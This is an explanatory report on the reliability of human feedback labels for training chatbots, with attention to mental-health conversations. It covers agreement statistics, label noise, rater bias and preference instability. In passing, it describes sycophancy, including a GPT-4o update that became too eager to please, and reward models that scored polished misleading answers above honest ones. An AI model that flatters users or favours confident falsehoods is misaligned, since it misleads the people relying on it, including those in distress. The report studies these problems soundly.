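# How reliable human feedback is for training chatbots, especially in mental health

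## How human feedback trains a chatbot and what makes a label reliable

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of an untuned model that receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then continues into Florida politics and facts about the calendar, whereas a tuned model stops after two sentences. Developers tune a model by training it further, partly on human judgements. People compare answers, score them or give them a thumbs up or down, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they approved. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

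Each recorded judgement is a feedback label. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public increasingly uses general-purpose chatbots for mental health support, so some of these labels now concern people in distress. How useful such a label is depends on who gave it, what that person could see, and how training uses it.

### Three kinds of human input

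Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has been sleeping badly but is otherwise fine. It gives him advice about bedtime routines, and he presses the thumbs-up. Later, a paid reviewer reads the exchange and marks the answer as poor because the chatbot never asked about his mood.

The man's account of himself is a self-report, meaning what a person says about their own state, history or needs without outside confirmation. His thumb rating is a feedback label from the user, the person the answer was for. The reviewer's mark is also a feedback label, but it comes from a rater, a crowdworker, clinician or other person who judges someone else's conversation.

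These can fail separately. The man may have left out that he drinks every night and still have meant his thumbs-up sincerely. Understating a problem in this way is called minimisation, and overstating it is called exaggeration. The reviewer may apply the guidelines correctly to a false history. Both labels depend on the man's self-report, which is not a label but is part of the text the chatbot was answering.

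In practice the categories overlap. In an early interface from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, raters held the conversation themselves and then chose between two possible answers, so they wrote the prompts but were not users in need. Lambert notes an open question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

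### From label to model

Lambert divides RLHF into three steps. The developer first trains the chatbot to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and trains a second model to predict them, and finally optimises the chatbot to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

The standard label is a comparison. A rater sees one prompt with two answers and says which is better, sometimes on a graded scale. Some early projects used eight levels, an even number that rules out ties. For training, they then reduced each rating to a win or loss, so "slightly better" and "far better" became the same label.

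To turn wins and losses into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When two replies have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers either one is 0.50. The probability of preferring the higher-scoring reply is 0.73 if the gap is one point and 0.88 if it is two. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores have no fixed zero. A high score means that a reply is better than the alternatives people saw, all of which may have been bad. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the fitted model as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device.

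The second model, the reward model, learns to produce these scores. Developers typically give a language model a new final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and answer together. For each labelled pair, training minimises the loss, −log P(chosen over rejected). The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model already scores the chosen answer two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points lower, so the label changes the model much more in the second case. A mistaken label therefore changes the reward model most when the model was confidently right.

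A reward model that gives each answer a single score also cannot represent circular preferences, in which people favour A over B, B over C and C over A (*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, 2026).

In the last step the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

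where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model has seen only a limited range of answers. Far outside that range it may give high scores to text that no person would like.

Commercial systems combine several rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta weighted a helpfulness model at 0.7 and a safety model at 0.3, both trained on annotators' comparisons. They then added a third model, trained on users' heart-shaped "Love" reactions, at a weight of 0.1 or 0.3.

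### DPO, KTO and the single thumb

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model. The penalised objective above has a known best solution, in which an answer's reward corresponds to how much more probable the new model makes it than the starting model did. DPO uses these probability ratios in the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a reward model's scores.

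Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single answers marked good or bad, rather than on pairs. It makes the good answers more probable and the bad ones less probable, relative to the starting model. This suits the data that products gather. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the free feedback companies receive is mostly a thumbs up or down on a single answer, which pairwise RLHF cannot use directly.

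Han and colleagues used reactions to single answers to train a classifier that predicts whether an answer will receive a Love. Only about 0.1% of messages in the Meta AI chatbot received one. The team built a dataset of one million examples, raised the share of loved answers to 10%, and labelled the rest zero. Answers without a Love therefore counted as negative examples, although a user may not react because the answer was bad, because it was merely adequate, or because they never press such buttons.

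### Which developers say they train on user feedback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, was trained with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. On its current help page, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI tells users that if they rate an answer, it may use the entire conversation for training, even if they have opted out of training in general.

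Anthropic's consumer terms are similar. When a user rates a reply thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's ID, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists training among the permitted uses. If a Google user has switched off activity storage but sends feedback, Google also receives the last 24 hours of their chats. It uses this material to develop its machine-learning technologies, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying answers, updated in August 2026. Google also employs raters in the sense used here, who read a subset of other people's chats, judge whether the replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones.

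Anthropic's and Google's documents permit training on users' ratings, which is weaker evidence that it happens than OpenAI's account of a particular update or Meta's published experiment. A company may use the ratings only to compare models, and Lambert says that practice varies by application. Under all three companies' terms, submitting a thumbs-up or thumbs-down also sends the conversation, so a user's self-report and rating can enter the training data together.

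### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgements of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a judgement measures what it is meant to measure. A label can be reliable without being valid. For example, Lambert lists a preference for long answers among the known biases in preference data, and raters who all share that preference will produce labels that agree closely but measure length.

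Across ten versions of Meta's model, the average score from a classifier that predicts Love reactions correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users went on to give them. The score therefore predicts Love reactions well, but nobody has shown that it measures whether an answer helped. The reactions clustered in personal writing, recommendations and what the team calls AI bonding, and people often used them to close a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues caution that the score, used alone, would mainly capture positive tone.

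The distinction between random and systematic error matters most when a developer pools many labels. Treat a rating as the answer's true quality, plus a lean that all raters share, plus noise peculiar to the occasion. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point, averaging 100 independent ratings cuts it to a tenth of a point. A shared lean of half a point is still half a point after 100 ratings, or after a million. A lean that belongs to one harsh rater falls in between, because a large and varied panel can dilute it. (All of this presupposes that the answer has one true quality, and for some answers that is itself in dispute.)

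### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to read and easy to inflate, since two people who approve of nearly everything will agree often without looking closely. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two raters judge 200 answers and agree on 150, their raw agreement is 75%. If each marks half the answers "desirable", chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. If each instead marks 80% "desirable", chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.22.

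Statisticians have long argued over that drop, which some call a paradox because the raters agree equally often in both cases. The drop seems to reflect a real difference between the pairs. In the even case, each rater rejects 100 answers, 75 of which the other also rejects. In the lopsided case, each rejects 40, only 15 of which the other also rejects, so when one rater rejects an answer, the other usually does not. The second pair is therefore much less useful to a developer who wants to catch rare, harmful replies.

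Scores on a scale need other measures of agreement, such as the intraclass correlation (ICC) and Krippendorff's alpha. The ICC is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or leftover noise. Researchers should state whether an ICC describes one rater or the average of several, because under the usual assumptions an ICC of 0.30 for a single rater becomes 0.56 for the mean of three. They should also state whether the ICC counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement, since some versions ignore it when one rater always scores a point lower than another. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing scores and with several kinds of scale. A value below zero means that the raters disagree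 more than they would by chance.

Researchers have not settled on how much agreement between raters is enough. In 1977 Landis and Koch proposed calling a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, but admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff asks for an alpha of 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions only. Jafari and colleagues give 0.40 as the usual minimum for the ICC. The even-handed pair above, at 0.50, would be moderate on Landis and Koch's scale but below Krippendorff's lower threshold. Psychiatry could hardly adopt his stricter threshold, since kappas in field trials of the DSM-5, its diagnostic manual, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78. A lenient threshold is easier to defend when a developer will pool many labels than when one person's score decides whether a reply to a suicidal user was safe.

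Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most methods sections included no agreement statistics. Readers often have no figure to compare with any threshold.

### Why mental health is a hard case

When developers train a chatbot, a reply to someone with depression is harder to check than an answer to an arithmetic problem. Jafari and colleagues stress that the consequences unfold over months or years, whereas the label comes within seconds from a user, or from a rater who will never learn what happened. The same reply may help one person and harm another because of facts that aren't in the text. The rater has only a transcript, without the body language and long history that a clinician would draw on.

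Laboratory tests cannot settle the matter later either, because biological tests in psychiatry serve mainly to rule out other explanations or to guide treatment. Common measures such as the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale, are also self-reports, and clinicians rarely treat them as definitive on their own. A man who plays down his low mood to a chatbot may well play it down on the questionnaire, and then both accounts will be wrong in the same way.

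## The view that rating errors average out

Many developers who train chatbots on human feedback expect raters' mistakes to cancel out. One rater misreads the prompt, another is tired and a third presses the wrong button. Because these mistakes are unrelated, they don't push the ratings in any one direction. Pooling enough labels therefore leaves only what the raters were all responding to, which on this view is the quality of the answer.

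The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the arithmetic for juries in 1785. Suppose five raters compare two answers, and each independently picks the better one 70% of the time. The chance that at least three of them pick it is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With 101 such raters, the majority is almost never wrong. But by the same formula, adding raters makes the majority less reliable when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. If the worse answer is flattering, for example, and each rater has a 60% chance of choosing it, the majority is wrong about 68% of the time with five raters and about 98% of the time with 101.

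| Raters voting | Majority right, if each rater is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each rater is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

If 60 out of 100 raters choose one answer, a developer cannot tell from the votes alone whether those 60 are right. Whether rating errors average out depends on how raters err, so the averaging view may hold for some kinds of prompts but not others.

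### Agreement in the founding papers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The roughly 40 contractors who supplied the labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced no training data agreed 77.3%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reports that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, which it calls poor. If chance agreement on a two-way choice is 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45, 0.55 and 0.26.

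The models improved despite rating errors. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, its untuned predecessor, 85% of the time. That is weak evidence against a shared bias, because even the raters who had supplied no training data came from the same vendors as those who had. Anthropic's result is stronger evidence that errors average out. Its team had hoped for a "wisdom of the crowd" and did not filter workers by agreement. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did on a sample of about 320 comparisons. It seems that a model trained on ratings from many error-prone people can judge better than a typical one of them.

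Part of the explanation is that agreement understates accuracy. Two raters who are each right 84% of the time, and who err independently, will agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). The same calculation gives 73% for two raters who are each wrong 84% of the time, so 73% agreement is reassuring only if one already believes that the raters are mostly right.

The rest of the explanation lies in what random flips do to a preference. Suppose careful judges would choose answer A with probability P, and a share ε of labels then flips at random. The share of recorded labels that favour A becomes

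P′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

If P is 0.90 and ε is 0.20, P′ is 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry model, this shrinks the gap between the two scores from 2.2 points to about 1.0, but A still scores higher, as it does for any ε below one half.

Rating errors can average out even when only one person labels each comparison. The InstructGPT team usually worked this way to save money, spreading the comparisons over its contractors. The averaging happened inside the reward model, which had to fit thousands of similar pairs at once and could not easily fit errors that followed no pattern, though it could still memorise them. Contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The pairs from one ranking were not independent judgements, because they all came from one person at one sitting. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the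 reward model overfitted after a single pass.

In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that single labelers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, while the majority vote of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If labelers and researchers were each right 83% of the time and erred independently, a majority of three would agree with researchers about 78% of the time, so the gain is close to what the averaging view predicts. However, the researchers had trained these labelers and kept only those who agreed with them often enough, and any error the two groups shared would count as a correct answer. The team still usually bought only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

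### How much noise training can absorb

Real preference data doesn't show which labels are wrong, so in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Google researchers Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) created data with known errors. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller model, with 770 million parameters, wrote eight answers to each prompt. The researchers grouped these into four pairs and labelled them with a chosen proportion of errors, from 5% to 50%. They either flipped labels purely at random, made flips likelier when the two answers were close in quality, or added random error to each answer's score. They then tuned the smaller model with DPO and counted how often the reward model scored its new answers above its old ones. They ran the experiment on summaries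 of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue.

Each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the tuned model beat the model it started from more than half the time. Training made the model worse only at 50% noise, where labels carry no information. The three kinds of noise did similar harm.

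Simple statistics predict a curve of this shape. The signal in each label shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2ε, so the number of labels needed for a given precision grows as 1 / (1 − 2ε)². This means about 3 times as many labels at 20% noise, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. Gao and colleagues' abstract leads with the 30-point loss, and later papers have repeated it. *ROPO* (2024), for example, cites it without mentioning that it applies only at very high noise rates. Published noise estimates for the datasets in use run from roughly 20% to 40%, so many of them fall in the range where extra noise still does fairly little harm.

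The experiment was limited to one alignment method, one family of small models and one type of noise at a time. More importantly, the labels still favored the better answer on average under every type of noise, so the experiment measured how much random error training tolerates, not the effect of systematic bias. An acceptable overall noise rate can also hide a much higher rate in some conversations. If 5% of a dataset's conversations concern someone in distress, and raters choose wrongly in 60% of those and 18% of the rest, the overall noise rate is about 20%. Gao and colleagues' curve suggests that rate is quite safe, but most labels in the conversations about distress favor the worse answer and would train the model to prefer it.

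### Training methods that expect wrong labels

If a developer knows roughly what share of labels has flipped, the loss can allow for it. Let L(recorded) be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and L(reversed) the loss with the label swapped. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

(1 − ε) × L(recorded) + ε × L(reversed)

With ε at 0.20, this loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner an 80% chance of being better, so no single label can push the model towards certainty. Robust DPO, from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), subtracts instead:

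[(1 − ε) × L(recorded) − ε × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

The robust DPO loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the loss on clean labels because the contributions of the wrong labels cancel. In experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's dialogue data, robust DPO beat both ordinary and conservative DPO. The proof covers random flips, which worsen the bound on performance by a multiplicative factor.

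Both formulas apply one flip rate to every pair. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) relaxes this assumption by changing how much each pair counts in training, using an additional setting that may need tuning for each new dataset. *RE-PO*, a recent framework, is instead based on the premise that labels vary in reliability because they come from people with varying expertise and inconsistent instructions, some of whom make little effort or are hostile. Other recent work estimates a separate flip probability for each example.

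Raters also differ in reliability. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each observer's error rates and the true answers together, starting from a guess at the answers and refining both in turn. For a two-way choice, the vote of a rater who is right with probability p then gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). That weight is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one good rater outvotes five mediocre ones. Without an answer key, though, the method estimates each rater's accuracy from agreement with the others. If most raters share a bias, they get the large weights, and a rater who noticed the problem gets a small one.

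A cruder remedy is to discard doubtful labels, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs whose answers differed clearly in quality. At a strict threshold, this removed more than half the data and still improved the model, except when labels were flipped purely at random, so that clear pairs were affected as often as close ones. But they measured clarity with the same reward model that had defined the correct labels, and developers have no such model. On real labels, Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally made their reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were still worth including, and dropping the raters with the poorest agreement did not help.

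Researchers have also made some progress on systematic rater bias. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the chatbot to match a reward model's scores instead of fitting the labels directly, and reports results similar to DPO's on unbiased data and much better ones on biased data. But developers still need a reward model, and one trained on the same raters' labels may have learned their bias too.

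### Ratings from 104 people

Most annotation projects use no more than three to five raters per item, too few to tell random errors from a shared bias. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) therefore asked 123 people in the United States to answer safety questions about the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving identical answers throughout, which left 104 raters for every conversation. Trust-and-safety experts also labelled the conversations.

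The crowd's majority and the expert label differed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts' verdict was unsafe and the crowd's was safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. Scatter cannot plausibly produce this. If 104 raters judged independently and each was right just 60% of the time on every conversation, their majority would go wrong in 2% or 3% of cases. Either the crowd leaned towards "safe" or the experts applied a different standard, which is quite possible, as they were in-house staff who write the guidelines for raters. (The rate itself should not be carried over to ordinary chats, because the team selected provocative ones.)

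Agreement also varied with the raters' backgrounds. On a standard measure of inter-rater reliability, Latine raters agreed among themselves significantly more than other racial groups did, whereas White raters were the most likely to converge on a single most popular answer. This variation counts against the simplest noise model, in which all raters are equally prone to random error, though it does not prove that the groups lean in different directions. Aroyo and colleagues avoid calling such differences bias and acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from careless rating and poor task design.

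Even a weak common influence on raters matters when the panel is large. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, averaging n raters reduces error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.1, a panel of 104 raters is equivalent to about nine independent raters, and no panel is equivalent to more than ten.

Raters sometimes disagree because a single question asks them to weigh several qualities at once. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When the researchers asked about each quality separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Two raters may agree that a reply is warm but risky and still vote differently because one cares more about the risk. Averaging their votes produces a compromise between their priorities, which a developer might reasonably want, but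 it doesn't correct an error.

### What would show that errors are independent

Raters who share a bias also agree with each other, so high agreement is not enough to show that their errors average out. To test this, a developer needs labels from several raters on at least a sample of items, and a reference judgement from outside the pool of raters. If errors do average out, the majority's error rate should fall as raters are added, at about the rate the formula predicts after allowing for some items being harder than others. If the error rate levels off instead, the raters share a bias that adding more of them will not remove.

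The direction of the mistakes matters as much as their number. For errors to average out, raters' wrong choices should favour longer answers about as often as shorter ones, and soothing answers about as often as blunt ones, after adjusting for how often each type was the better choice. Anthropic's data would probably fail this check. Crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, although their instructions stated that lying isn't helpful. In its three most confident mistakes on a separate test, the reward model scored a polished, misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

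Another check is whether two raters from the same country, agency or age group make the same mistakes more often than two raters from different ones. OpenAI did a partial version of this check by training reward models on ratings from four-fifths of its labelers and testing them on ratings from the rest. Accuracy fell from 72.4% on the labelers used for training to 69.6% on the others. The small drop means the labelers had much in common, but this could be a shared sense of quality or a shared weakness for confident prose.

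Each check has to be run separately for each kind of conversation, because raters' errors can be independent when they judge summaries but not when they judge replies about grief. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticize the averaging view in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and report that raters' inconsistency can itself lean in one direction. But they accept that pooling works when raters understand the question the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers. They think many comparisons between clearly better and worse answers meet these conditions. The conditions are much less likely to hold when raters judge replies to someone who may be hiding how bad things are. The outside reference is also hardest to find in these cases, because psychiatrists, the obvious people to ask, can themselves disagree in systematic ways.

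## The view that many ratings do not measure preferences

Averaging ratings only makes sense if each rater has an opinion of the answer and sometimes misreports it. In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that raters always have one. A paid rater who has to score a chatbot's reply to "Hello" will put the slider somewhere even without an opinion of it, and the dataset stores that number in the same form as a considered judgement. They argue that developers should find out which ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They don't want to abandon RLHF, and they think ratings range from no signal to a strong one.

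### Four kinds of response

A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 found only weak correlations between the answers the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. Jon Krosnick, a survey researcher, later argued that people without an opinion answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option in a survey changes the spread of answers a great deal.

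A *constructed preference* is a real reaction that the rater forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out this account in 1995. People may choose A over B and then give B the higher number, and they judge a treatment differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. A rating based on a constructed preference carries some information, though different wording might have reversed it.

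A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in the task or in how the rater carried it out, such as misreading the scale. A *genuine preference* is stable over time and when the question is reworded, fits the person's related views and predicts their choices elsewhere. Ghafouri and colleagues would train on genuine preferences and exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. They treat constructed preferences and artefacts mainly as reasons to redesign the task.

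The proposed tests all look for inconsistency. A rater who scores the same item differently on another day may have no attitude towards it. A score that changes with the wording suggests a preference constructed on the spot, and a choice that changes when two answers swap places suggests that the rater is taking shortcuts. Researchers can also check whether a rater's responses to several items about the same value are coherent. But none of these tests detects a rater who consistently answers a different question from the one intended. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could pass every test, but their pooled labels would mix two qualities.

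### The same answer rated twice

Raters in preference datasets rarely see the same item twice, so the team used two datasets that allow some comparison. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants talked to 21 language models and scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the score as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it.

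Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of near-identical prompts from the same person, using a similarity threshold of 0.9, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts within raters. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent.

Many of those 136 pairs are weak evidence. The prompts matched exactly in 135 of them, but the replies matched in only 65, and the same model wrote both replies in only 44. In the other 70 pairs with matching prompts, the rater may have thought one reply was better than the other. The paper also reports a median inconsistency rate of 56% for individual raters, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. The 56% is close to the 55% in an appendix that counts about 44,000 pairs, and a pool that large probably includes different models'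 replies to the same opening message.

The 44 exact repeats are stronger evidence. Their scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers classified each case by hand, asking among other things whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the exchange. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt.

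The 57% figure covers only cases the team selected because the scores disagreed, so it is not the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a preference about them. The repeats also may not test stability over time, because some may have appeared on the same screen. After the opening message, PRISM showed people two replies from the same model together, and two short replies could easily be identical.

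### The same request in different words

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri's team lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and found seven pairs of related prompts. Of the 673 resulting pairs of scores, 240 (36%) were at least 15 points apart.

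The 36% figure overstates the problem, because the team expected four of the seven pairs to receive different scores. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps. Raters scored the second higher, as the team expected, by an average of 23 points. Such gaps still count towards the 36%.

The better evidence comes from the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent. For these pairs, raters' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

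| Subject of the two prompts | Mean harm score, first wording | Mean harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Many people changed their scores between the app prompts, but the averages barely moved, so averaging across raters would have dealt with the inconsistency. On the reactor prompts, which one rater scored 100 and 0, the average fell by 15 points, and adding more raters would not have closed that gap. The reactor prompts may not be equivalent, though. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Li and colleagues had used a language model to write 11 versions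 of each seed request, from benign to clearly harmful, so similar prompts in their dataset may differ in harm by design.

### Whether inconsistent raters lean one way

Random inconsistency would still average out, so a great deal rests on the claim that it leans in one direction. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme they then computed

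inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of a random set of that rater's scores

The paper treats a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. According to the paper, filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

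I would put less weight on the ratio than they do.

 

A rater who scores self-harm prompts at 20, 40, 60 and 80 according to how dangerous each one is, and does the same for every other theme, gets a ratio near 1, as if they had no preferences. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 30 gets a ratio of 0. The prompts in PluriHarms vary widely in severity, so the ratio may partly separate people who judge case by case from people who condemn whole topics, and those who condemn whole topics could well give higher scores. Even if the lean toward stricter ratings is real, it does not show that the stricter raters are right.

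The 18.6% figure may combine two separate results. In the appendix, the team repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, with 50 as the cut-off for harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. These add up to 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%. If the figure does combine the two, removing the less consistent half alone would change the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

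The team did not test whether filtering improves a trained model, and calls this an open question. Developers also could not easily screen out inconsistent raters during recruitment, because age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent.

### What raters fall back on

If people without an opinion chose at random, their labels would add noise to the data without biasing it. They do more damage when they all rely on the same cue, which sometimes comes from the instructions. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a human-labelled dataset, instruct raters to slightly prefer the shorter of two responses they consider tied. This is a reasonable way to break ties, but the dataset then records a preference for brevity that the rater may not have had.

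Raters also respond to tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and found that assertiveness skewed how often annotators perceived factual errors. They also found that overall preference scores underweighted factuality, and offered preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

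The evidence on length is more mixed. In PRISM, longer replies scored higher, as did replies that ended with a question. But formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in scores, and Kirk and colleagues had told the models to stay within 50 words, so length could have little effect. *Peering Through Preferences* reports that human scores did not rise with length in its 2023 data.

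A reward model can nevertheless learn to rely on length when the labels are noisy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped some of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data and trained reward models on the result. In the smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Presumably length is easier to learn than quality, so the model still learns it when noise weakens every pattern in the data. This counts against the averaging view, because the errors were random and the model still favored longer answers.

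Some crowd workers use language models to produce their responses. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. From keystroke records and a classifier for synthetic text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The estimate is three years old and concerns writing, so it doesn't give a current rate for preference labels. A click on one of two answers also leaves far less to analyse than a summary does. A worker who passes every comparison to the same chatbot might even look unusually consistent, so repeating items would not expose the practice.

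### Noise, inattention or no opinion

Defenders of standard methods can reply that a richer noise model, with separate error rates for raters and items, would account for all of this. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but answer that a rating with no information about values needs different treatment from one that is informative only under a particular wording.

It is hard to tell whether a rater has no preference or has one and misreports it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared replies to their own ChatGPT queries and repeated the task three days later. They favoured the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. If they had a settled preference on every pair but misreported it 20% of the time, their choices would match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest,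 the probability would also be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. A third round would not distinguish the two explanations, since both predict three matching choices 52% of the time. Political scientists have had the same argument about Converse's findings. In 1975 Christopher Achen attributed much of the instability in such surveys to vague questions rather than to absent opinions.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri's team responds that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. This doesn't rule out inattention, because people may well pay less attention to a greeting than to a question about abortion.

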